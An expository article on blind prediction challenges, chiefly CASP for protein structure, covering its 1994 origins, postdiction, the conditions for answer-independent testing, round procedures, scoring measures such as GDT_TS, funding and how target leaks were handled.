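# Blind prediction challenges such as CASP as a model for testing answers independently of the answerer

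## Why predictions came to be tested against results nobody had published

In a blind prediction challenge, people commit to answers before the correct results are public, and other people produce the results and score the answers. The best-known is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has tested computer predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. An entrant is any person, team or program that submits answers. A target is one question, in CASP usually one protein, and the true result is the measurement against which assessors score the answers. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to the Text REtrieval Conference, a US government evaluation of search systems, and credits CASP with making it prominent in computational biology. Later challenges in that field have covered protein function, drug-like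 molecules and medical images.

### Sequence, structure and the gap between them

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids. Its sequence is the order of the amino acids, and its structure is the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, such as carrying oxygen (haemoglobin) or letting glucose into cells (insulin). Biologists know about 200 million sequences, which they can read cheaply from genes.

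Structures take far more work to determine. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Max Perutz and John Kendrew needed more than two decades to determine the structures of haemoglobin and myoglobin this way, as Saplakoglu (2024) recounts in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, and for years afterwards a doctoral student could spend a whole degree on one protein. Researchers can also use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy and, more recently, cryo-electron microscopy. They deposit structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries. It held 747 in 1992, and more than 140,000 by the time Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold2, the program that dominated CASP in 2020.

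Even a measured structure is an imperfect standard for judging predictions. Schwartz and colleagues point out that crystallisation puts a protein in a highly unnatural environment, and that many proteins are flexible, so the experiment captures only one of the shapes they take.

The hope of predicting a protein's structure without laboratory experiments goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who found in the 1950s that unfolded proteins could refold into their correct shapes by themselves. The amino acid sequence must therefore contain the information that determines the structure, but that information is hard to extract. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain trying every possible fold would take impossibly long, yet real proteins can fold within a thousandth of a second. A program cannot try every fold either, and the early crystal structures were too irregular to suggest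 simple rules.

Proteins that share an ancestor usually have much the same fold, so a predictor who finds a relative of the target in the PDB can use the relative's structure as a template and model only the differences. Without a template, the predictor has little more than the sequence and some physics to work from.

### Postdiction

At the start of the 1990s, protein structure prediction seemed to be advancing quickly. Researchers had new simplified physical models of the protein chain and a new technique called threading, which scores how well a sequence fits each fold in a library of known folds, and they were publishing many successes. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), real applications did not keep pace, and some of the reported successes appeared as though they might have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors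 already knew the structures they were predicting. *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (Scientific American, 2020) reports that when other scientists tried the published methods on other proteins, the methods did not perform as claimed. *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction* (Gu and Bourne) lists users' worry about over-optimistic claims among the reasons for a common test.

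Postdiction does not require fraud. John Moult, a crystallographer who had moved into computation and co-founded CASP, told Saplakoglu that the problem was not that the field was "a load of crooks". Computational researchers worked in a virtual world whose rules they wrote themselves, and they could replace a rule when it failed. A prediction method of the time had many adjustable parts, such as the penalty for gaps in an alignment or the choice among several candidate models. Someone who already knew the structure could keep adjusting them until the output resembled it, and might sincerely regard the result as a prediction.

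A small example of that pull appears in an abstract in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Meeting on Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (1994). Neil Clarke of Johns Hopkins ran a five-year-old threading program on a protein called BphC, and the program consistently matched it to the enzyme catalase. Clarke suspected on circumstantial grounds that another enzyme, glycolate oxidase, was the better match, and openly reported trying "very hard", without success, to get the program to produce that match. With the solved structure available and a few more settings to adjust, the same effort could well have ended in a published success.

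### The 1994 experiment

Moult's remedy was to use proteins whose structures nobody had published. Researchers had made blind predictions before. At the 1994 meeting, an Oxford group cited its own earlier forecasts of local structure in several protein families, made before experimenters had solved the structures. But the field lacked a shared set of targets, a deadline and outside judges. In *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995) justified the experiment by arguing that a method's usefulness can be assessed objectively only if predictors do not know the answers.

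Unpublished protein structures were hard to obtain. *Blindfold predictions*, Moult's appeal to crystallographers, reports that a pilot request to 12 laboratories yielded six candidates. The goal was about ten structures for each of three categories of method. The organisers then sent mass emails, asked personal contacts and pleaded at scientific meetings. They obtained information on 33 proteins, some nearly solved and others solved but not yet discussed in public. Several could not be used because the laboratory did not finish in time or released the structure without giving predictors enough notice. Entrants submitted predictions for 24 proteins.

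The organisers worked just as hard to recruit entrants, since a test that the leading groups avoided would have revealed little about the field. Thirty-five teams took part. All the known threading groups agreed to join, as did all but one of the comparative modelling groups that the organisers considered key. Among those working without templates, four people whom the organisers considered key either stayed out or never submitted anything. Moult and colleagues left readers to draw their own conclusions about these absences, but noted that everyone who entered was risking their reputation.

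Predictors collected the sequences from a public file server and had until each target's expiry date to submit their predictions. The organisers moved these dates as the laboratory work progressed. The prediction period ran from March to the end of October 1994. A separate team of scientists from outside the organising group assessed each category.

| Category | What the predictor starts from | Predictions | Targets | Lead assessor |
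|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative modelling | A template with a clearly related sequence | 34 | 7 | Michael James |
| Threading | A library of known folds, with no detectable relative | 66 | about 20 | Shoshana Wodak |
| Ab initio | The sequence and general knowledge of proteins | 29 | about 20 | Fred Cohen |

The assessors had a month to finish before everyone met at the Asilomar conference centre in California that December. They reported mostly poor results. Defay and Cohen (1995), in *Evaluation of current techniques for Ab initio protein structure prediction*, reviewed entries from 12 groups on 14 proteins and concluded that accurate prediction of a full structure was not yet possible, although predictors could sometimes identify a fold when it recognisably resembled a known one. Lupas and colleagues describe the 1994 predictions for targets without templates as essentially random.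 Templates helped, but entrants struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template they started from, and refining a model with energy calculations seemed only to make its errors worse.

Lemer, Rooman and Wodak (1995), in *Protein structure prediction by threading methods*, counted 86 threading submissions from nine teams, while the organisers counted 66. They analysed the 44 submissions for the 11 targets that turned out to have known folds. At least one team named the right fold for nearly every one of these targets, but each team succeeded on a different set, so no single method was reliable. Even where the fold was right, the position-by-position match between sequence and structure was generally very poor. If the nine teams had each published only their successes, the literature would have shown threading working on protein after protein. The failures became visible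 because every team worked from the same list of targets and could not withdraw an answer after seeing the structure.

The founders acknowledged weaknesses in their experiment. Predictors could not tell how seriously colleagues would take the outcome, so some worked harder than others, and a difference in scores might reflect effort more than method. Some teams submitted only one prediction, which is not enough to judge a method. The organisers had not decided at the start what information entrants should supply, and the assessment methods changed during the experiment. The results also described one moment in a changing field. For these reasons, Moult and colleagues asked readers not to use the results to condemn or exalt any group. "Plenty went wrong with these predictions", they wrote, and they considered this the main value of the exercise, because the field now knew fairly precisely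 where its methods failed. They also concluded that anyone who claims an algorithm can predict should have to show it in a blind test.

### What makes a test independent of the answerer

The 1994 experiment was a prospective test, in which entrants commit to their answers before they can see the true result. The structure may already be recorded in a laboratory notebook, as long as no entrant has access to it. A retrospective benchmark uses results that were already public or known to the answerer. Most published evaluations are retrospective because such benchmarks are inexpensive and anyone can rerun them at any time.

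The same target can serve in both prospective and retrospective tests. The proteins of CASP16, the 2024 round, were prospective for its entrants but retrospective for the 12 general-purpose AI coding agents that *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) later tested on them. The best agent averaged 56.9 on GDT_TS, CASP's 0 to 100 score for how closely a predicted protein backbone matches the experimental one, when it could consult sequence and structure databases, and 24.1 when it could not. Lupas and colleagues put largely random models at around 20, so the agents had evidently not memorised these structures wholesale. A high score without databases would have been harder to interpret, because it could have come from skill or from memory. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that memory explains much of what such models now achieve on proteins.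 One partial remedy is to use material newer than the model. If the model no longer learns and cannot look anything up, the end of its training then serves the same purpose as CASP's deadline. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether models could guess the next amino acid in 56 proteins that first became public after the models' training ended and had no close earlier relative, and found that the latest Claude models still could.

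Keeping the result from the answerer is only part of what Moult's design achieved. An answer-independent test is one whose question, true result and scoring cannot be shaped by the one whose answer is on trial, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. The answerer does not know the true result.
2. The answer cannot affect the question or the true result.
3. The scorer does not favour an answerer.

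Postdiction violates the condition on knowledge. The other two conditions fail whenever researchers evaluate their own methods, as they often do. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018), in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, observe that essentially every paper introducing a new method in computational biology reports that it beats all the others, which cannot be true of them all. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, estimated the size of this bias for programs that clean up data from a chip measuring chemical marks on DNA. They compared 19 pairs of methods, and in the papers that introduced the newer method of each pair, it came out ahead in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In 77 later comparisons by researchers who had developed neither method, the newer one won 64.3%. The newer methods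 were therefore better on average, but by much less than their inventors' papers suggested. Buchka and colleagues call their small survey illustrative, and they describe several sources of the bias. Researchers report the datasets on which their method did well, so the results determine which tests are counted. They also choose the measure that makes it look best, and they look for a bug when their own program does badly but accept a rival's bad result.

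A scorer can favour one side without meaning to. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) say that researchers running a neutral comparison should have no preferred method and roughly equal experience with each one, a standard they admit is very hard to meet. The first CASP, in 1994, partly met it. Its organisers belonged to the community of predictors, so it mattered that outside teams did the judging. But the assessors changed the criteria as they went along. Lupas and colleagues describe CASP as doubly blind, with assessors seeing only group numbers, though the founders' account of the first round mentions no such masking. The condition on influence was the easiest to satisfy, because experimenters had picked the proteins for their own reasons and no prediction could change how a protein folds.

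The same conditions apply to an oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions. People who cannot judge its answer need a test, and they may be tempted to ask the oracle to design it. Suppose the oracle predicts the wrong structure for a protein and suggests confirming the model with standard energy software. The wrong model may pass, perhaps because the oracle used the same software to build it, or because the software cannot distinguish good models from bad. Zheng and colleagues found that feedback from Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, and from a traditional energy function barely beat random guessing at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. The user then mistakes the passed test for a second piece of evidence. This can happen without any deception, because an honest mistake about the protein can carry over into the choice of test.

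## How a CASP round is run

Moult still chairs CASP. CASP17, which he and four other organisers ran in 2026, kept the basic plan of 1994. Since then the organisers have added automatic entrants, a second stage for many targets and much more elaborate scoring. They have also widened the subject from single protein chains to complexes of several chains, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that switch between shapes. One CASP17 target, a complex of the human enzyme METTL16 with an RNA called MALAT1, went through nearly every step of the current procedure.

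### From the laboratory to the deadline

A structure becomes a target when the laboratory working on it offers it to CASP and agrees to keep it confidential. According to CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, the laboratory can offer it by web form, by email, or by ticking a box when depositing the structure in the PDB, which then withholds it for eight weeks. The laboratory must wait at least a month after the offer before making the structure public, including in preprints, conference abstracts or pictures on a web page. The organisers decide within three days whether to use the structure. They prefer structures that AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, gets wrong. In return for the targets, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in the journal issue devoted to the round.

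The laboratory can supply the sequence before it has finished its work, then supply the coordinates (the measured position of each atom) by 1 September, when the prediction season is over.

Laboratories had until 10 July 2026 to offer targets. On 16 July the organisers posted the METTL16 complex on CASP's *Target List* (2026) as target M1435. The entry gave the complex's size as 622 residues (the protein's amino acids plus the RNA's building blocks). It also named both molecules, so entrants could read whatever biologists had already published about them. The list normally gives the number of copies of each chain in a complex, but this entry had only "UNK", for unknown.

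| Date in 2026 | What happened to the METTL16 target |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Organisers released it as M1435, without the number of copies |
| 19 July | First deadline for servers |
| 30 July | First deadline for human teams. Organisers re-released the target as M2435, with one copy each of three chains |
| 3 August | Second deadline for servers |
| 13 August | Second deadline for human teams |
| 13 to 16 August | Other entrants estimated the accuracy of the submitted models |
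| 1 September | Last day for laboratories to deliver coordinates |

In CASP, a server is a program that receives the sequence and returns its models without human intervention, usually within 72 hours. Human teams usually have two weeks and may combine any software with their own knowledge. The organisers reserve some targets for servers alone. Separating servers from human teams shows readers what a program can do unaided and what experts can do with it. The server results are closer to what a biologist would get from running the program independently.

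CASP lets each team submit up to five models per target, and more in some special categories (*Questions and Answers*). Teams put the model they trust most first, and assessors publish rankings both by each team's first model and by its best one. The two rankings can differ a good deal. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ranked the group Kiharalab first by best models but lower by first models. Even the group that was best at ranking its own models put its best one first for only about 60% of targets. Someone who needs a protein's structure and has no experiment to compare with has to rely on the first model, so the ranking by best models overstates how useful a method would be to that person.

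A team could also gain extra chances by entering several times under different names. CASP's *Registration Instructions* therefore limit the same set of people to one human team and one server, unless they convince the organisers that their entries test different methods. Organisers and assessors can also disqualify entries that turn out to be too similar, but they do not apply these rules very strictly. At CASP16, one laboratory entered five predictors under the name MULTICOM, and four of them placed in the top five in the main stage for complexes. *Accurate Prediction of Protein Complex Stoichiometry*, a paper on the method behind them, reports that all five used identical or slightly modified versions of one component, so the number of top places is a poor guide to how many independent methods did well.

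For many complexes, the organisers work with CAPRI, a related experiment on how proteins bind to each other. CAPRI's *Round 65* covered 54 CASP17 targets, including the METTL16 complex. CAPRI's team and the CASP assessors both evaluate the models. CAPRI also runs a separate test in which teams pick the best models from a shuffled, anonymised pool.

### Withholding the number of copies

Many proteins work only as assemblies of several chains. The stoichiometry of a complex is the number of copies of each chain in it, and a modeller who gets it wrong will usually get the overall shape wrong too. Before CASP16, the organisers always told entrants the stoichiometry. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this made the test easier than real research, because biologists often do not know the stoichiometry before they have the structure.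 In 2024 the organisers withheld it for two weeks for 30 of the 40 protein complexes, nine RNA complexes and three mixed ones, then re-released the same targets with it. They wanted to encourage teams to predict stoichiometry, measure how well they did, and find out how much knowing it improved the models.

In CASP16, many groups found the right stoichiometry (the number of copies of each molecule in a complex) for about 70% of targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). They usually found it by looking at related complexes whose structures were already public. Working biologists would do the same, but the method depends on a relative being available. Zhang and colleagues found that large assemblies, and complexes that differed from their known relatives, remained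 difficult. Software alone did less well than teams with access to related structures. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the public AlphaFold3 server, using its own confidence scores to choose between options, got the stoichiometry right at the first attempt for 14 of 41 targets (34%), and within five attempts for 22 (54%). Those targets included RNA and mixed complexes, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 70%.

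A wrong chain count can spoil the model of even a single chain. HtrA, an enzyme from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease, forms a complex of six identical chains. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group Kiharalab tried several numbers and chose twelve. In the twelve-chain model, neighbouring chains swapped parts, which distorted each one. After the organisers gave the correct number, the group submitted a six-chain model in which part of the individual chain had the right shape, but the contacts between chains were still poor.

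More than 60% of the 28 leading groups improved when they learned the stoichiometry, but some of this improvement came from the two extra weeks they got in the second stage. For a long, thin protein from a virus that infects bacteria, the MULTICOM team went from a bent model to a straight one. The stoichiometry had been easy to guess, and the model improved because the team knew that such proteins are normally straight and built it in overlapping pieces. Many teams also relied on the AlphaFold3 server, which allowed 20 jobs a day per account, so the extra time let them make more attempts. To isolate the effect of the stoichiometry, the organisers would have needed a comparison group that got the extra time without being told the stoichiometry.

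In CASP17 the organisers planned to use the two stages for protein complexes in general. Three days after the second release, they also gave entrants a large set of ready-made models from MassiveFold, a project that runs versions of AlphaFold thousands of times with varied settings. CASP16 had tried this with about 8,040 models per target. The sets helped some weaker groups but generally did not improve the best results, because the leading teams already generated many models of their own. Zhang and colleagues worry that computing effort is coming to count for more than new ideas in CASP. Sharing the models is one way to reduce the advantage of groups with more computing power.

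### Who is kept from knowing what

Entrants know the sequence, usually the name of the molecule and eventually the stoichiometry, but they must not know the structure. A laboratory can deliver its coordinates after the last prediction deadline, so the organisers might not have the structure during the season either, in which case they cannot accidentally pass it on. Sometimes they do not even know the stoichiometry. They do know who has entered. Entrants must send any questions to the organisers and may not contact an assessor.

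During the prediction period, only the people who determined a structure are certain to know it, and the test depends on them keeping it confidential. They do not rank the entrants, though many later write about how useful the models of their protein would have been.

The organisers hide the groups' names from assessors by providing anonymised scores through a password-protected system, which Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues describe. The names cannot stay hidden throughout, because assessors also read the teams' descriptions of their methods and choose whom to invite to speak, so the anonymity protects the scoring more than the interpretation that follows.

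The other protection is a rule that assessors may not compete in the category they judge. For CASP17, CASP (2026) named Dawid Zyla of the University of Colorado for immune complexes, Ronan Keegan of a British government laboratory for difficult proteins, Janani Durairaj of the University of Basel for drug-like molecules, and teams for RNA and for molecules with several shapes. The rule covers one category in one round, so people move between judging and competing. Rhiju Das of Stanford helped assess RNA predictions in CASP16. Other scientists took over for CASP17, and CASP's *Servers Queries* lists five servers whose names begin with "DASLAB", apparently from Das's laboratory. Few people understand RNA structure prediction well enough to judge it, and most of them also develop methods. The masked names matter because completely separating judges from competitors would leave CASP with less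 competent judges.

### GDT_TS, the standard score

When the coordinates arrive, the Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, compares each model with them. The best-known measure is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and asks what share of the residues it can bring within a given distance of their measured positions. It does this for 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å), an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring residues along a protein chain are about 3.8 Å apart. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages:

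GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60% of a model's residues lie within 1 Å of the right place, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the model scores (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5.

The four cut-offs limit how much one badly modelled region can lower the score. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so a few large errors dominate it. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 90 residues perfectly but leaves a loose tail of ten residues 30 Å from their correct positions. When the correct part is superimposed on the experimental structure, the root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 Å, which looks like a failure. GDT_TS is 90, which better reflects a model that is right nearly everywhere.

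Flexible joints cause a similar problem on a larger scale. If a protein has two rigid parts, or domains, and a model gets both right but sets them at the wrong angle, no single overlay fits both. Assessors therefore divide some proteins into evaluation units and score each separately. In CASP16 they kept neighbouring domains together only if most groups had predicted their relative orientation correctly, so the entrants' combined answers helped determine how the assessors divided the proteins. This is an exception to the principle that scoring should be independent of the answers, although no single entrant could have influenced the division much.

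### Why assessors use more than one number

GDT_TS covers only the backbone, and it tends to give large proteins lower scores because a small angle error in one place shifts everything further along the chain. It also no longer separates the best groups. The median of the best GDT_TS scores for single proteins passed 90 in 2020 and has hardly moved since 2022. Assessors now prefer a stricter version, GDT_HA, which halves the distance cutoffs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å and can still distinguish between models that both have excellent GDT_TS scores. If 30% of the residues in the earlier example were within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA would be (30 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 65.

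For single proteins in CASP16, Yuan and colleagues combined nine measures. They gave a weight of one-sixth each to GDT_HA, the quality of a team's own error estimates, and how much the model would help a crystallographer solve the structure. Two other measures counted for one-eighth each, and the remaining four for one-sixteenth each. These four included measures of side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone, and of whether the arrangement of atoms is physically plausible.

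Yuan and colleagues first converted each measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model's score exceeds the average for that target. If the average GDT_HA on a target is 70, with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 85 has a z-score of 1.5. This keeps easy targets, on which everyone scores high, from hiding differences on hard ones. Yuan and colleagues gave missing predictions a z-score of −2 and raised any lower z-score to −2. Assessors in other rounds have often raised all negative z-scores to 0, so groups aren't penalized for failing on a target or skipping it. Yuan and colleagues justified the −2 floor, which rewards consistency, by noting that most groups now succeed on most targets.

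CASP lets assessors add new measures, though it asks them to report results under the previous round's criteria as well where possible. An assessor could in principle pick weights that favour a preferred method. Yuan and colleagues tested how much their choices mattered by removing each measure in turn, and the top groups stayed largely the same. Only a much higher weight for physical plausibility changed the ranking substantially. They also redrew the set of targets at random 1,000 times to see which differences between groups were likely due to luck. Zhang and colleagues used the same technique in the complexes category and concluded that there was no single winner.

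Entrants could exploit the standard scores for complexes. When a model has more chains than the real complex, the usual software picks the best match for each real chain and ignores the rest. For a complex of two chains, an entrant could put several alternative versions of the pair into one model without choosing between them, and the software would score the best one. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and wrote a procedure that also scores every contact in the model against the real complex, then takes the lower of the two scores. They report no entrant who did this on purpose. Since the assessors introduced the new procedure during the evaluation, entrants could not have tuned their models to it.

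The assessors also adjusted the scoring for antibody targets, counting only the contact between the antibody and the molecule it binds. That is the only contact a drug developer cares about. An antibody's own chains fit together in much the same way every time, so a program can predict the contacts between them easily and get a high average score while getting the binding site wrong.

They also looked at difficult models by eye. On HtrA, many models scored reasonably well on contacts between chains but had the wrong overall shape. The real complex has a large hole in the middle, probably for trapping the proteins that the enzyme cuts up, but AlphaFold tends to pack chains tightly. A missing hole would matter to a biologist, but an average over contacts does not reveal it.

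Inspection sometimes casts doubt on the experiment. One CASP16 protein scored poorly because most entrants modelled a flexible loop as a spiral. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the spiral may be a real alternative shape that the measurement did not capture. For three other targets, the predictions fitted the raw electron microscopy data well enough that an assessor could suggest improvements to the experimental structures. Predictions can therefore affect the published structure that serves as the correct answer, which makes the test slightly less independent. This effect is limited because a suggested correction has to fit the raw data better than the original structure did.

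### What CASP16 and CASP17 found

CASP16 drew 110 research groups from 22 countries, up from 35 teams in 1994. The groups submitted over 128,000 predictions using 200 methods. The 101 targets came from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries, which determined the structures by X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy in almost equal numbers. With so many laboratories contributing targets, no single laboratory's choices or mistakes could decide the outcome.

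The results depended heavily on the kind of molecule:

| Category | Main result in CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | No wrong folds; accuracy close to the limit set by experimental error |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| RNA | Poor without a template; AI methods no better than older ones |
| Drug-like molecules | AlphaFold3 placed about half accurately enough to guide a chemist |
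| Molecules with several shapes | High accuracy on previously unknown shapes for one of ten targets |

For single proteins, a server from Jianyi Yang's laboratory had the highest average score, whereas human teams had beaten servers for most of CASP's history. Most successful entrants in CASP16 built on AlphaFold and did slightly better than AlphaFold alone by searching more thoroughly for related sequences or making many more attempts per target.

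Predictions of complexes had improved enormously in 2022, and CASP16 brought at most a modest further gain. The best group's average score for contacts between chains, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on ordinary complexes. But ColabFold, a public version of AlphaFold2 that the assessors used as a fixed baseline, rose just as much, from 0.43 to 0.47, which suggests that the targets were easier. After matching targets from the two rounds for difficulty, Zhang and colleagues found that the best models had improved from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference that could be due to chance. A group called kozakovvajda unexpectedly succeeded on over 60% of antibody targets using mainly a traditional physics-based method, but the assessors did not declare a breakthrough because there were only eight such targets.

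AlphaFold3 comfortably beat every participating group at placing drug-like molecules in proteins, though the organisers caution that many of these molecules resembled ones already in the PDB. Entrants did badly at predicting how tightly the molecules bind. Giving them the experimental structures did not help, which indicates that the difficulty is in getting from structure to binding strength. The organisers attribute the poor RNA predictions mainly to a lack of examples to learn from, as the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

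The organisers chose the CASP17 categories to focus on these weaknesses. Before the season ended, CASP (2026) had counted 269 registered groups (195 human teams and 74 servers) and 25,945 submissions. The organisers scheduled the assessment's release for the day before the conference in Rome at the end of November.

In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, led by Wei Zheng and Xiangfei Meng. The team reportedly came first for single proteins, stoichiometry, immune complexes and protein complexes overall, and first among servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and then selects among their models, much as the leaders of CASP16 did. The information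 came from the Tianjin centre. The article gives rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show whether the winners came closer to experimental accuracy on antibodies or only did better than their rivals.

### Who pays for the test

CASP charges nothing for its main product, a public assessment of other people's methods, so it needs outside funding. The organisers' overview of CASP16 acknowledges a grant from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That grant ran out in 2025, which put the next round in doubt. Google DeepMind, a former entrant, then made a one-time gift. It is unclear who paid for the rest of CASP17. Its web pages still name the NIH institute as sponsor, but that line may be left over from the expired grant.

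The gift added to existing ties. John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as do other developers of prediction methods, such as David Baker. DeepMind did not enter CASP16, but another research group entered its AlphaFold3 server, and most of the other entrants used DeepMind's programs. DeepMind therefore has an interest in how the field judges those programs.

Funding CASP does not give DeepMind access to unpublished structures or control over what the laboratories measure. Favouritism in scoring is harder because the assessors work elsewhere and see group numbers instead of names. CASP also publishes the predictions and numerical results, so an outsider can recalculate a suspicious ranking once the experimental structures are public. A funder could more easily influence which categories CASP offers, since a company benefits from a category that suits its product,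 and nobody could tell from the scores that an unfavourable one had been left out. The CASP17 categories give no sign of this, and the organisers deliberately looked for targets on which AlphaFold3 fails.

Dependence on a few funders also threatens the test's survival. Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues note that earlier blind challenges for drug-like molecules, most notably D3R, have all stopped, and CASP had to revive that kind of test in 2022. A single gift gives the donor less influence over future rounds than yearly support would, but the organisers must then raise money again before the next round.

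## How answers leaked, and what CASP did about it

CASP depends on laboratories keeping their structures confidential until predictions are submitted, but sometimes a structure gets out early. A leak is any information about the true result that reaches entrants before the deadline, and an entrant can benefit from one without being dishonest. Many prediction programs search the PDB for templates, and a program that downloads the PDB's weekly update could find the target's own structure and copy it without its developers noticing.

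### Where leaks come from

The best-documented route is an early release of the structure. In CASP7, the 2006 round, the organisers cancelled four of 104 targets after their automatic tracking system found that the structures were already public, according to Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. The release can also come from a laboratory other than the one that offered the target. On 4 June 2026 CASP released target M1370, a complex of an RNA and a protein from a rhinovirus, one of the viruses that cause colds. The organisers cancelled it the next day because another group had released a structure. Even the servers, which have the shortest deadline, had two days left to submit. The other group had made no promise to CASP, so the original laboratory could not have prevented the release by keeping its own structure confidential.

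Papers and preprints have also given structures away. At the CASP16 conference, Kryshtafovych, who works at the Prediction Center, listed two targets that the organisers had cancelled because of public preprints. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers cancelled two of 31 refinement targets in the 2018 round after the structures were published unexpectedly early. Refinement, which means improving a model that someone else has built, starts only after the ordinary predictions for the target are in, so the structure has to stay secret for longer. Even a preprint without the coordinates can compromise a target, because a picture of the fold may be enough to choose between two candidate models.

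Leaks through conferences are possible, but the organisers have not publicly attributed a cancellation to one. CASP's terms for laboratories ban conference materials, which suggests that the organisers take the risk seriously. A talk or poster is harder to monitor than the PDB because a few dozen people may see it and it may leave no record that an automatic search could find.

Leaks through personal contact are the hardest to rule out, because predictors and experimenters often know each other and a remark about an unpublished fold would leave no trace. The organisers' reports describe no such case, although the suspicion of cheating came up after AlphaFold2's results in 2020. The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that such leaks never happen.

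The organisers can make mistakes too. In CASP16 they cancelled two first-stage targets because of a wrong sequence and an unintentional disclosure of the stoichiometry. It is unclear from Kryshtafovych's slides who disclosed it. The organisers had withheld the stoichiometry to make the test more realistic, but this also gave them more information to keep secret.

### Cancelled targets, round by round

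CASP also loses targets because laboratories do not finish their structures in time. This wastes the entrants' work but gives no one an unfair advantage. Published counts of lost targets do not always separate these cases from leaks.

| Round | Leaks | No structure in time | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP6 (2004) | 11 cancellations, causes not itemised | | |
| CASP7 (2006) | 4 of 104 | 2 | 3 structures of poor quality |
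| CASP13 (2018) | 8 of 75 for both causes together | | |
| CASP14 (2020) | None reported | 8 of 65 | |
| CASP15 (2022) | None reported | 5 of 98 | |
| CASP16 (2024) | 2 (preprints) | 3 | 2 first-stage targets (wrong sequence, disclosed stoichiometry) |
| CASP17 (2026), RNA and DNA targets only | 1 of 66 | None reported | 1 wrong sequence |

Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (2007), call leaks "a particular problem in CASP6". Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues contrast the 11 cancellations in CASP6 with the four in CASP7 to show that the new precautions had worked. They don't give a reason for each of the 11, so some may not have been due to leaks.

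*Target highlights in CASP13* (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019) gives a single figure that covers both missing structures and early releases. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) attributes all eight cancellations in that round to unsolved structures. *CASP14 data and statistics* (Kryshtafovych, 2020) gives different numbers because it counts 84 regular targets, after the organisers split one large protein into ten. Nine of the 84 had no structure, and assessors cancelled five more for unstated reasons, which could include a leak. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* (Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues, 2023) again mentions only missing structures.

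In the rounds where the organisers counted leaks separately, CASP lost less than 4% of its targets to them. It has often lost more to missing structures, about 12% in CASP14. But the leak figures include only leaks that somebody noticed. Cancelling a leaked target removes it from everyone's score and mainly shrinks the sample, while a target whose leak goes unnoticed stays in the results.

### Holds and deadlines

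In the early rounds, each laboratory could usually offer only one protein. By 2006 nearly all the targets came from structural genomics centres, which determine protein structures in large numbers. Four of these centres each submitted more than 20 sequences for CASP7. The organisers could therefore make a standing arrangement with a few big suppliers, under which the PDB would hold back each finished structure a centre deposited for a few weeks while entrants made their predictions. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues say the hold lasted three weeks, while Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues call it a "4-week CASP hold".

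This arrangement reduced both kinds of cancellation. The structures were already solved, so CASP rarely had to cancel a target for lack of one, and the PDB controlled the release date. The centres also worked fast enough for CASP to reach its long-standing goal of 100 targets. The drawback was that a handful of suppliers now decided which proteins the test would contain.

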